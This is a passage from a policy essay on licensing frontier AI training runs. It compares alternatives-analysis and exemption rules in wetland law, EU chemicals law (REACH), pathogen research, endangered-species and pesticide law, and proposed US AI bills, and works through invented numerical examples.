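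*Certified Safe* also proposes that developers consult the regulator informally while designing a model, to find out which features they could hope to show are safe. A company would then learn about a likely refusal before committing hundreds of millions of dollars. The regulator could start new developers with a lower computation limit and more frequent hold points, then relax both as their forecasts proved accurate.

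## Showing that no less risky alternative would do

A training run can meet every safety limit and still be a mistake, because a safer plan might have achieved the same thing. Approval under Belfield's scheme depends on whether the risk is low enough. Permit laws for some other hazardous activities also require an alternatives analysis, in which the applicant compares its plan with less risky ways of achieving the same purpose and explains why none of them would do. American wetland rules have required one since 1980, and the EU added a similar duty to its chemicals law in 2006.

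### Why the purpose matters so much

Suppose a company wants to build a shopping centre on a marsh. It first states the project's purpose, then lists the options, such as other sites, a smaller building or no building at all. It drops the ones that aren't feasible, compares the harm the rest would do, and justifies its choice.

The statement of purpose largely decides the result. Dozens of dry sites might do if the purpose is to sell clothes and furniture to people in the area, but the marsh may be the only site left if the purpose is to build a 60-acre centre beside one particular motorway junction.

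American courts sometimes reject an agency's definition of a project's purpose as too narrow. *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) concerned a plan to dam a creek in southern Illinois and supply water to the city of Marion and a nearby water district. The Corps had defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it did not properly examine using separate sources. A federal appeals court held that the Corps had excluded reasonable options by defining the purpose this way.

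Which alternatives count also depends on the date used for the comparison. In *Bersani v. EPA*, a developer wanted to build a mall on a wetland in Attleboro, Massachusetts. A drier site was available when the developer began looking, but a competitor had acquired it by the time the developer applied for a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted the site as an alternative anyway, and the appeals court agreed. A training licence would similarly need to count the alternatives available when the developer began planning, because a developer that has already bought 100,000 chips for one huge run will see every smaller plan as wasteful.

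### Wetlands

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit to put dredged or fill material into US waters, including many wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers issues most of these permits under guidelines written by the EPA. The main rule, in eCFR's *Restrictions on discharge*, forbids a discharge if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative has other serious environmental drawbacks. According to vLex, the Corps may in effect authorise only the least damaging practicable alternative.

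An alternative is practicable if the applicant could carry it out, considering cost, existing technology and logistics in light of the project's overall purposes. It can involve land that the applicant doesn't own but could reasonably obtain. An alternative can be practicable even if it would earn less than the applicant hoped.

The rule is stricter for wetlands and other "special aquatic sites". If a project does not need to be in or near such a site to fulfil its basic purpose, the rule presumes that alternatives elsewhere exist and would do less harm, unless the applicant clearly demonstrates otherwise. A mall, unlike a marina, does not need to be near water. Because the presumption depends on the *basic* purpose, a company cannot avoid it by describing its mall in great detail. The detail matters only later, when the Corps decides which options are practicable.

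Missing evidence counts against the applicant. Under the text that J. J. Keller reproduces, a project does not comply if there is too little information for a reasonable judgement. Even if there is no alternative, the Corps must refuse a project that would significantly degrade US waters, and the applicant must take practicable steps to reduce any remaining harm.

*The Steepest Hurdle in Obtaining a Clean Water Act Section 404 Permit* (Schutz, 2005) uses its title to describe this test. The test's difficulty varies. An EPA memorandum lets officials vary their decisions with the severity of the harm, and *Practicable Alternatives for Wetlands Development Under the Clean Water Act* (Mandelker, 2018) finds that the Corps has substantial discretion and that practice can differ significantly.

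The best-known figures on the cost and delay of getting a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers appear in Justice Scalia's opinion in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006). The average applicant for an individual permit spent 788 days and $271,596, not counting changes to the design or work to offset the damage. These figures are more than twenty years old and cover the whole permit process, not only the alternatives analysis. The Corps refuses few applications outright, but this is weak evidence of leniency because applicants can move or shrink a project to avoid a refusal.

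### Chemicals

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, includes a list of especially harmful substances, including some that cause cancer. After a set date, companies may use a listed substance only with authorisation from the European Commission. A company can get authorisation by showing that it adequately controls the risk. Otherwise, it must show both that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Officials consider whether switching to an alternative would reduce the overall risk and whether the applicant could afford to switch.

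In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an applicant has to show. The case concerned two lead-based pigments that are carcinogenic and toxic to reproduction. In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses, including yellow road markings. Two member states and Norway told the Commission that nobody used the pigments for yellow road paint on their territory, and one of those states had banned this use 20 years earlier. In 2016 the Commission authorised all six uses anyway, on condition that buyers used the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough.

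Sweden sued and won, first in the EU's General Court in 2019 and then on appeal. The Court of Justice confirmed that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, and that the Commission must refuse permission if the applicant fails to do so. The Commission may accept negligible doubts after a thorough examination. But it was plainly still in doubt when it granted permission. Its main condition only repeated the legal test, and it told buyers to send in evidence about alternatives afterwards.

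The Commission also argued that an alternative was good enough only if it performed at least as well as the original. The court replied that this standard would be unlawful, because it would block the replacements that REACH is meant to encourage. This is the most useful part of the judgment for AI, because a developer could nearly always show that a smaller model scores slightly lower on something, and under the Commission's standard that would be enough to rule the smaller model out.

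In *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21), the court annulled parts of an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) attributes the annulment to an inadequate risk assessment and poor information on alternatives. According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), applicants must now describe the use narrowly enough to allow a real comparison, so a phrase like "various items" is too vague. They must also justify the function and level of performance they need from the chemical, and provide solid evidence if they say that customers would reject a substitute. The Commission found 12 pending applications incomplete by these standards.

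### What the chemicals test costs and achieves

The EU's chemicals agency (ECHA) put the average cost of applying for authorisation at close to €200,000 per use in *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), based on a survey that 40% of applicants answered. The delays are a bigger problem. Expert committees have ten months to draft an opinion, according to an ECHA presentation. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, but the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (June 2025) found that it took 14.5 months on average. Discussions with member states added months or years. At that pace, an AI developer would wait about two years for a draft decision on a run that might take 117 days.

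The European Commission rarely refuses applications. Hunter (2021), in *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, complained that it had rejected only a few of almost 200. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could not easily refuse more, because the expert committees had supported almost every application. It also listed seven cases where it had proposed refusal, including DCC Maastricht's pigments. The applicants in two of these withdrew first.

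A company that applies in time can keep using the chemical while it waits. In the pigment case, annulling the authorisation would have let the company keep selling without its limits, so the court kept the annulled decision in force until the Commission made a new one. In the chromium case, the court did this for only a year, so from April 2024 companies could use the substance without the old conditions until the Commission decided again. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies were filing incomplete applications to gain time. A training licence can avoid this problem if developers may not begin a run while their application is pending.

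ECHA's review reports more encouraging results. For 24 of the 54 listed substances, the agency had received no applications or expected none, which suggests that companies had switched to alternatives or stopped using them. When 24 authorisations came up for review, the volume that companies applied to use had fallen by 97%. The agency was assessing its own system, and companies moving production abroad would also reduce applications and volumes. Still, the figures suggest that having to justify using a dangerous substance can change what companies do, even if officials seldom refuse.

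ECHA also found that applicants exaggerate benefits. For carcinogens, they claimed €41.4 billion a year, which the agency's experts cut to €8.7 billion. A common error was to count all the revenue from a product instead of the loss a refusal would cause. *Lost at SEA*, a report by the campaign group ChemSec, adds that applicants tend to ignore the harm an authorisation does to companies that sell safer substitutes or have already paid to switch.

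### Pathogen research and environmental impact statements

The review of risky pathogen research is closer to a training licence, because it happens before the experiment does. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for research expected to create or enhance potential pandemic pathogens. Before the department funded such an experiment, reviewers had to find that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.

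Whether a less risky alternative would do also depends on how the question is worded. A scientist who wants to know which mutations help a flu virus enter human cells can often study them in a harmless virus that carries only flu's surface protein. But experiments on the harmless virus won't show whether those mutations let the complete flu virus spread between mammals.

In 2024 the White House published a broader policy that was due to replace the framework in May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The 2017 test is therefore more useful as a model for other laws than as a guide to what researchers must show today.

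The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is much weaker. Federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing, but the agency does not have to choose the least harmful one. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The wetland guidelines allow the Corps to reuse a NEPA comparison in most cases, so a comparison that only informs the decision under NEPA can determine the outcome under the guidelines.

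### Four alternatives to a training run

Anthropic's draft bill has an alternatives test, but according to Nathan Calvin, it leaves the work to the officials who want to stop a model. A training licence could instead follow wetland and chemicals law and require the developer to compare at least four options in its application.

A developer could use an existing model instead of training a new one, which adds little new danger and avoids the cost of training. The model could belong to another company, just as a practicable alternative site for a mall can belong to another landowner. But if officials told every newcomer to rent a model from OpenAI or Google, the licence would protect the companies that already lead. An existing model should therefore count as an alternative only if the newcomer can get it on reasonable and dependable terms.

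A developer could train a smaller or narrower model, giving up one of the three properties that Aguirre considers dangerous in combination: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It could build a highly intelligent specialist model, a general model that needs constant human oversight, or an autonomous agent that works only in a limited area. Aguirre also thinks developers could combine such tools into larger systems that people still control. That may be right for many tasks, but a large enough collection of tools, connected by software that selects among them, could regain autonomy and generality, so the regulator would have to assess the combined system.

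The developer could train the same model with more safeguards, such as using a stronger sandbox, leaving out data on dangerous pathogens, or keeping the model off the internet. Wetland law treats such measures as a separate duty that applies after the site is chosen. For a training run, it makes more sense to compare them as alternatives, because safeguards can change the risk as much as the model's size does.

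One alternative is to delay the training run. Delay could make the run much safer if methods of monitoring models improve, whereas it seldom makes filling a marsh less harmful. Aguirre would postpone the most powerful systems until science and government are ready for them. An application could be more specific and state what the developer expects to learn in the next year and how much this would reduce the risk.

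A regulator could also borrow the wetland presumption. If the basic purpose of a training run does not require a very large general model, the regulator would presume that a safer option exists until the developer shows otherwise. The presumption would apply to a run meant for translating documents, but not to one meant for studying how very large models behave.

Officials will rarely know enough to check what a developer says about the alternatives. REACH deals with this through public consultation. In the pigment case, one participant reported that substitutes were on sale in the EU for all six uses, at least under certain conditions. A licensing agency could publish a short summary of each application and invite comments from companies that make specialised models. These companies would have commercial reasons to find fault, but they would also know what their products can do.

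### An example: new antibiotics

Suppose a company wants to train a general model with 3×10^26 FLOP and expects it to find 20 promising antibiotics over the next five years. Officials value each antibiotic at $500 million, for a total benefit of $10 billion. They put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.0005. That is half the limit of about 0.001 calculated earlier for a benefit and loss of this size, so the run passes a test based on risk alone.

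The company first describes its purpose as building a general model that can do all pharmaceutical research without human help. Only the proposed run fits that description. The regulator changes the purpose to finding antibiotics that work against resistant infections, and the company then compares five options. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Antibiotics found | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Net benefit |
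|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the proposed model | 20 | $10bn | 0.0005 | $5bn | $5bn |
| Train it with stronger safeguards | 18 | $9bn | 0.0003 | $3bn | $6bn |
| Wait a year, then train it | 16 | $8bn | 0.0003 | $3bn | $5bn |
| Train a narrow chemistry model and use it with an existing general model | 17 | $8.5bn | 0.0001 | $1bn | $7.5bn |
| Use the existing general model alone | 12 | $6bn | 0.00001 | $0.1bn | $5.9bn |

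The proposed model finds the most antibiotics, but the narrow model is the better choice. To prefer a riskier plan with benefit B₁ and risk p₁ over a safer one with benefit B₂ and risk p₂, society needs roughly

B₁ − B₂ > (p₁ − p₂)L

where L is the loss from a disaster. Here the proposed run offers three more antibiotics, worth $1.5 billion, and adds $4 billion in expected losses.

The four laws would treat this table quite differently:

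| Rule | Result for the proposed run |
|---|---|
| Wetlands | Refused. Only the existing model is allowed, if 12 antibiotics are enough to serve the purpose |
| REACH | Refused if the narrow model is a suitable alternative, even though it finds fewer antibiotics |
| Pathogen research | Not blocked by the alternatives test, because no safer option is equally effective |
| NEPA | Allowed, once the regulator has published the comparison |

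Copying the wetland rule exactly would be too cautious, since it would give up five antibiotics to avoid a risk worth taking. The pathogen rule is too permissive, because it would rule out a much safer method for even a tiny loss of performance. Regulators would do better to refuse a training licence when a feasible alternative has a higher net benefit, and to treat the alternative's lower performance as a drawback, not a disqualification.

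Narrow models are not always safer. A model trained on molecules and proteins could help someone design a toxin or a pathogen. If the narrow model in this example needed 10^24 FLOP and were trained mainly on biological sequences, its compute would have been ten times the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. If its chance of causing a disaster were 0.0006 instead of 0.0001, its net benefit would fall to $2.5 billion, the lowest in the table. The comparison has to cover every serious danger, just as the wetland rule excludes alternatives that cause other significant damage.

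The forecast numbers of antibiotics are even harder to trust than the risk estimates. Developers cannot yet predict particular skills well, so a forecast of 20 may be indistinguishable from a forecast of 17. The developer also has an incentive to choose a high figure. If it had exaggerated as much as REACH applicants did for carcinogens, the real benefit would be about $2 billion, well below the expected loss. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the developer to try the best available models on the stated purpose before applying. A few weeks of results would be better evidence than a confident forecast, and would cost far less than the run.

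### Models with no single purpose

The main objection is that frontier developers train a model to be good at nearly everything, rather than for a single purpose such as finding antibiotics, and customers then find uses that nobody listed. A regulator that counts only the listed uses therefore underestimates the benefit, but if it lets the developer define the purpose as general ability, no specialised alternative would qualify.

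The history of chromium under REACH supports this objection. Companies in aerospace, car making, packaging and many other industries use hexavalent chromium compounds. Some suppliers applied on behalf of whole supply chains and described the uses so broadly that nobody could compare the alternatives properly. After the court insisted on more precision, many users applied individually. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* reports that this resulted in about 230 applications from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium, and a severe backlog.

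The Commission has since decided that authorisation is the wrong tool for these compounds. Doyle's *Authorisation and Restrictions* (2025) describes ECHA's proposed replacement, a general ban that exempts six categories of use if they stay within fixed limits on exposure and emissions. According to CDX, the Commission has extended many of the existing chromium authorisations to July 2030. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported that the Commission dropped its plan for a full revision in April 2026, so the test itself remains.

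If the compute threshold were high, AI regulators would not face hundreds of applicants and could probably avoid the backlog. They would still have to deal with each model's wide range of uses. The Commission advises chemical companies that they can group similar products instead of analysing each one, and the same approach could partly solve this problem. A developer might use half a dozen groups, such as software, scientific research and office work, and say how much of the expected benefit comes from each. For every group, it would compare the new model with existing models and specialised tools. If existing models could already provide $85 billion of a predicted $100 billion benefit, only the remaining $15 billion could justify the extra risk.

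Any such list would miss some of the value. A general model can connect fields that separate tools would not, and its most important use may be one its developer never considered. The developer could claim this as a general benefit but should have to support the claim with evidence from earlier models, such as how much of their value came from unplanned uses. The regulator should also consider that some unplanned uses are harmful.

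A sensible rule would base the test on the benefits the developer uses to justify the run. A company that says its run is worth the risk because it will cure diseases should have to show that a safer system could not provide most of the same benefit. A company that cites only the general value of a more capable model would not have to compare it with a chemistry tool. It would still have to explain why it could not take a smaller step, use stronger safeguards or start a year later, since all three are possible whatever the model is for.

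## Hardship exclusions and other exemptions

A developer that cannot meet these tests, or does not want to spend months trying, may ask for an exemption. It could argue that its run is plainly harmless, that refusal would cause it a disproportionate loss, that the public badly needs the model, or that it began work before the law existed. Lawmakers in other fields have accepted all four reasons, but on very different terms.

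If a licensing test is based purely on danger, the only exemption that fits it is one for low-risk runs. Suppose the law refuses any run with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A run with a 1 in 100,000 chance would pass anyway, so excusing it from a full application only saves time. The other exemptions don't fit because a run with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster is just as dangerous if its developer will go bankrupt without it, if hospitals are waiting for the model, or if training began the day before the law passed.

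A test that weighs benefits against risks can count public need as a benefit, so a model that hospitals need would score higher. The developer will already have included that benefit in its application and should not get credit for it twice. Hardship to the developer hardly affects the result. If a developer owes rent on chips it cannot use, the rent it loses is income for the chips' owner. Society loses the work the chips would have done, but the model's estimated benefit already includes that work. The case for a hardship exclusion therefore rests on fairness to people who relied on the old rules, and on the risk that a harsh law might lose support.

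### Endangered species

Section 10(b) of the US Endangered Species Act closely resembles a hardship exclusion for AI. It covers people who signed a contract involving a species before the government gave notice that it was considering listing that species as endangered. The applicant must prove "undue economic hardship", such as a substantial loss from not being able to carry out the contract. Officials can grant the exemption only if they also publish a finding that it will not disadvantage the species.

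The exemption can last no more than a year, and officials can limit the quantity of animals or plants it covers. The year starts with the first notice, and a listing often takes about a year to complete, so much of that year can pass before the ban begins. There is no widely cited count of these exemptions, and they have played little part in disputes over the Act.

Section 7(h) of the Endangered Species Act allows exemptions for public need. The Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise projects that are likely to jeopardise a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress responded by creating a committee that can exempt a project if at least five of its seven members agree. The members are six senior federal officials and a representative of the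 affected state.

The committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any option that would conserve the species, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation. It must also find that neither the agency nor the applicant made a forbidden irreversible commitment of resources while officials were studying the danger to the species. An exemption normally lasts as long as the project and comes with measures to reduce the harm. These controls have a large gap, because the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires one.

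From 1978 to the end of the 1990s, the committee decided only three cases. It approved the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, with protections for whooping cranes. In 1992 it exempted 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon, though the government later withdrew its request. It unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. The dam was about 95% complete, but the committee's economists found that even the remaining cost was more than the dam was worth. Congress then exempted the dam in a 1979 spending bill.

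### Methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to end most uses by 2005. These countries could ask for critical-use exemptions where losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible substitute.

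Growers took their evidence to their national government, which had to persuade the other countries in the treaty. An expert committee reviewed each request, and the countries set the permitted tonnage for each year. A country also had to show that it was reducing emissions and working to develop substitutes. The United States was the largest user of these exemptions:

| Year | US exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
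|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

At first, the exemption made the ban ineffective. The treaty had limited American production and imports to 30% of the 1991 level in 2004, but in the first year of the ban, the exemption let growers use more than that, partly from old stocks. The permitted tonnage then fell by more than 97% in eleven years, and the American exemption ended after 2016.

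The treaty also exempts methyl bromide that exporters and port authorities use to stop pests from crossing borders. This exemption has no cap, and countries do not have to justify it to one another every year. Worldwide use under it stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades. Substitutes may be harder to find for treating cargo than soil, but the annual limits probably explain part of the difference.

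### Pesticides and unapproved drugs

American pesticide law lets the EPA allow an unapproved use in an emergency. Only a state or federal agency can apply. For a typical farm emergency, the applicant must show that the situation is urgent and not routine, that no approved pesticide or other feasible method would work, and that growers face a significant economic loss. The EPA must also judge the environmental risk acceptable.

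An emergency pesticide exemption usually lasts up to a year, or up to three years for quarantine against an invading pest. In a crisis, a state can authorise the pesticide's use on its own authority for 15 days. The EPA received several hundred exemption requests a year in the early 2000s and approved most of them.

States can apply for an emergency exemption again the next year, so these exemptions can become routine. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's approval of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide, because the agency had too little evidence about its effects on bees. The EPA then granted many states emergency exemptions to use it on cotton and sorghum, in some cases for several years in a row. European governments repeatedly used a similar power to allow insecticides that the EU had banned, until the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the power did not cover seeds treated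 with them.

Expanded access lets seriously ill patients take a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved. For a single patient, a doctor must judge that the drug probably carries no more risk than the disease. The FDA must find that no satisfactory alternative exists, that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and that supplying the drug will not interfere with clinical trials. The manufacturer must also agree. Permission generally covers one course of treatment. Congress's audit office reported in 2017 that the FDA had received almost 5,800 requests over four years and let 99% of them proceed.

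That approval rate is less alarming than it looks, because manufacturers turn some patients away before a request reaches the FDA. Patients who take the risk have also agreed to it and stand to benefit. Neither is true of most people whom a dangerous training run might harm, so the FDA's approval rate is a poor guide for AI.

### Quick approval for low-risk runs

CAIP's 2024 model bill has a fast track for systems that need a permit but seem harmless. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the form would be less than two pages. The bill's examples of systems that should qualify include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators.

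These examples are defined by purpose, although a system's danger depends mostly on what it can do. Mowshowitz makes this objection and doubts that image generators belong on the list. He also quotes a reader, Jules Robins, who worries that some narrow tasks may turn out to require powerful models with broad abilities. A model that predicts supply and demand extremely well, for example, might have to understand much of the world economy. A fraud detector could also be a frontier model with a little fine-tuning. Two pages may be enough, but they should state how much computation went into the system, which model it started from and how it scores on tests of dangerous skills.

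Early versions of California's SB 1047 based exemptions on capability. Before training a model, a developer could exempt itself from most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for error and for changes that others might make to the model. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would be no more capable than a model that was already exempt or that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Under the first version, a developer obtained the exemption by making a "positive safety determination". A later version called the exemption a "limited duty exemption".

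The developer would have certified this to the state under penalty of perjury, without waiting for approval. A developer that certified in good faith but turned out to be wrong would have had to report the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stop using the model until it complied. The legislature removed the exemption before passing the final bill.

The comparison with an existing model was a good idea, since developers can predict a new model's abilities much more reliably when it follows existing models than when it surpasses them. But a new model that is no more capable than one kept behind monitoring and security can still add considerable danger if its developer plans to publish the weights. A fast track could use the comparison as long as the new model has equal safeguards and an official, rather than the developer, decides.

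The CAIP bill also provides for application fees, with exemptions for research, open-source and fast-track applicants and support for small businesses, but it doesn't specify amounts. Mowshowitz thinks a fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Waiving a fee doesn't reduce safety, because the applicant still has to meet the same conditions.

### Open models and research

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Supporters mostly argue that the public needs open models because outsiders can study, adapt and use them without depending on a large company. CAIP's bill requires officials to weigh these benefits against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and forbids them to decide automatically either way.

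Mowshowitz thinks this clause cannot work. He counts eight criteria for a deployment permit and finds that an open model would fail five of them. Its developer cannot trace who uses it, keep it out of particular countries, control later changes or shut it down, and users can remove its safety training. He argues that officials who apply the criteria honestly can never let a developer publish a high-concern model's weights.

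That conclusion is sound for release, but openness matters less while the weights are still on the developer's own machines. A developer could therefore receive a training licence on the usual terms and face the harder question of release later. It should have to say in its application whether it intends to publish the weights, because a company that learns only after spending $560 million that it can't publish will press hard for an exception.

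Research exemptions are riskier than they sound. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research, which made sense when few universities could afford a frontier run. An exemption for any run with a research purpose would be much broader, and would have covered the runs behind the Hugging Face break-in. A university that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP needs the same containment as a company. Low fees and help with paperwork would serve most academics better than an exemption.

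### The federal bills of 2026

No hardship clause has been found in the federal AI bills of 2026. Their sponsors have mostly reduced the burden by setting size limits, delaying the start date or exempting existing products.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the closest proposal to a training licence. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and the companies building them would need a federal charter (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary,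 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no hardship relief.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit current chatbots, and Casar has promised that nobody is coming to take away people's ChatGPT. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above 10^25 operations, or deploy one they had not yet released. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a company could keep offering a chatbot but could not retrain it to fix a newly discovered danger. In this case, an exemption would make people safer. CAIP's 2024 bill also has a clause protecting existing systems.

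Sanders's March bill on AI data centres was stricter and would halt construction already under way as well as new projects, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act exempts smaller companies through its definitions. In its July version, since revised, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted a company as a large frontier developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and if it and its affiliates had both received more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. As with the revenue test in New York's RAISE Act, a laboratory with no revenue would have escaped the duties on large developers however much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise these limits but not lower them.

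The July version also gave developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, or until 90 days after they first qualified as large, if that was later. A year is reasonable for writing a document, but under a licensing law a developer could complete three consecutive 117-day training runs in that time, so a rule for training needs to start earlier or impose temporary conditions.

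Two other plans put less weight on size. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, but one that would apply to the release of advanced models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters would give small companies an easier route without exempting them. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework and not yet a bill.

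### A developer with contracts it cannot cancel

The strongest claims of hardship will probably come from large companies. An opinion article in Common Dreams says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. On those figures, the company would owe about $41 billion a year even if a regulator stopped its training.

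A smaller, hypothetical case shows what relief might involve. Before anyone proposed a licensing law, a developer rented 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, and it can cancel only 20,000 of them. The law takes effect with a year left on the contract, and the regulator will not license the large run the developer had planned.

The developer still owes 80,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2, or about $1.4 billion. It will put that figure in its application, but the figure overstates the loss. If it can rent the chips to others at $1.50 an hour, it recovers $1.05 billion and loses $350 million. If several developers do this at once and the price falls to $1, it loses $700 million. It could lose less by using the chips to serve its own customers.

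Suppose the planned run would bring society $10 billion if it went well, but has a 0.002 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. A stronger sandbox, outside monitoring and strict hold points would reduce the chance of that loss to 0.0008 and the benefit to $9 billion.

| Response | Expected benefit minus expected loss to society | Developer's loss on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the run, no relief | $0 | $350 million |
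| Full exemption | −$10 billion | None |
| One-year exemption with the extra safeguards | +$1 billion | None |
| Refuse the run and pay compensation | About $0 | None |

Full exemption is a bad bargain because it spares the developer a $350 million loss but exposes everyone else to an average loss almost 30 times as large. Compensating the developer would cost far less, although taxpayers would have to fund it and officials would have to check the developer's figures.

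The exemption with conditions does best in this example, but only because the safeguards reduce the risk to 0.0008, below the ordinary limit of about 0.0009 for a $9 billion benefit. A run that safe deserves a licence without an exemption. The exemption can reasonably let the developer finish some of the required work late. For example, the developer might start the run while it finishes its comparison with less risky plans, as long as the regulator has already checked the containment. If the regulator has not checked it, the 0.0008 figure is only the developer's claim, and the exemption has moved the burden of proof to the state.

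If relief covered every contract signed before the law took effect, developers would have a reason to sign long, inflexible ones while Congress debated. Section 10(b) of the Endangered Species Act avoids this by covering only contracts that predate the first official notice. An AI law could set its cut-off at the date its sponsors published the bill, and pay only for losses the developer could not have avoided by renting out the chips.

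Common Dreams proposes a tougher approach for the future, a power to pause training that no take-or-pay contract can override. Such a contract makes the customer pay for capacity even if it goes unused. If the proposal only means that a company must stop training despite its contract, any licensing law would have the same effect. If it also cancels what the company owes under the contract, the loss passes to the data centre's owner, which may have borrowed heavily to build it. New contracts could specify who pays when a regulator stops a run, which would give both sides a reason to plan for it.

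### Too many exemptions or too few

A licensing law without exemptions could severely burden small developers, but how many it would affect depends mainly on the compute threshold. If an application costs $2 million to prepare, it adds about 1% to the $190 million cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP but more than doubles the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP. A high threshold would therefore spare most small developers without requiring officials to judge individual claims of hardship. A lower threshold would need an effective fast track, or it would also discourage new companies from entering the market.

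Even committed supporters of regulation have accepted some relief for smaller firms. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, although the center's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

Refusing relief can also backfire politically. At Tellico, a committee rejected the claim after careful examination, but Congress had the dam completed anyway. The methyl bromide exemptions were embarrassingly large at first, but they helped keep the United States in a system that eventually ended almost all farm use. A licensing law that bankrupted a well-known company in its first year might be repealed before it could prevent any harm.

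Exempting AI training runs is riskier than exempting uses of methyl bromide. Ozone damage builds up from thousands of farms, so a treaty can allow a few hundred exempt tonnes while total use falls. But a single exempt training run could cause the entire disaster that the licence is meant to prevent. Only a handful of companies would apply, so one exemption could also leave a large share of leading developers outside the rules (a fifth, if there are five).

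Hardship should never excuse a developer from containing its model, securing the weights or stopping at a hold point. Relief could safely cover fees, deadlines and some paperwork, and could include money for contracts that predate the bill. The same limits should apply to defence projects. A clause like the one in the Endangered Species Act, which lets a single official require an exemption, would give any developer with a military customer an obvious way to avoid them.

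## Who decides, how fast, and with what penalties

CAIP's 2024 model bill has the most detailed plan for the body that would rule on applications. It would create a new federal agency, with a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. A panel of three officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application. Zvi Mowshowitz would change that title because the judges are supposed to be human.

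### From filing to decision

Suppose the invented developer from earlier applies to train a model with 3×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Staff would first check that the application is complete, and this check can determine when the review period begins. If the period begins at filing, a developer can submit thousands of disorganised pages that take officials weeks to sort. If it begins only when the agency accepts the application as complete, officials who have fallen behind can delay it by repeatedly finding something missing. A published list of required contents and a ten-day limit on the check would restrain both sides.

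The technical review comes next. Under CAIP's bill, the agency would choose the three panel members at random, and they would have 60 days to evaluate the application with help from private technical evaluators. Sixty days is about half the length of the invented developer's planned run. The evaluators would compare that developer's past forecasts with what happened, attack its sandbox and look for ways to steal the weights.

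The panel could then approve the run, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. The bill's examples of conditions include outside audits, limits on computation, mandatory insurance and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into the developer's systems.

Random selection makes it harder for a company to cultivate friendly judges, but it also makes decisions less consistent. Mowshowitz worries about this, and sees no easy answer to the question of what to do when a refused company applies again. Suppose a panel decides by majority, and only 20% of the judges in the pool would approve a particular run. The chance that at least two of the three approve it is

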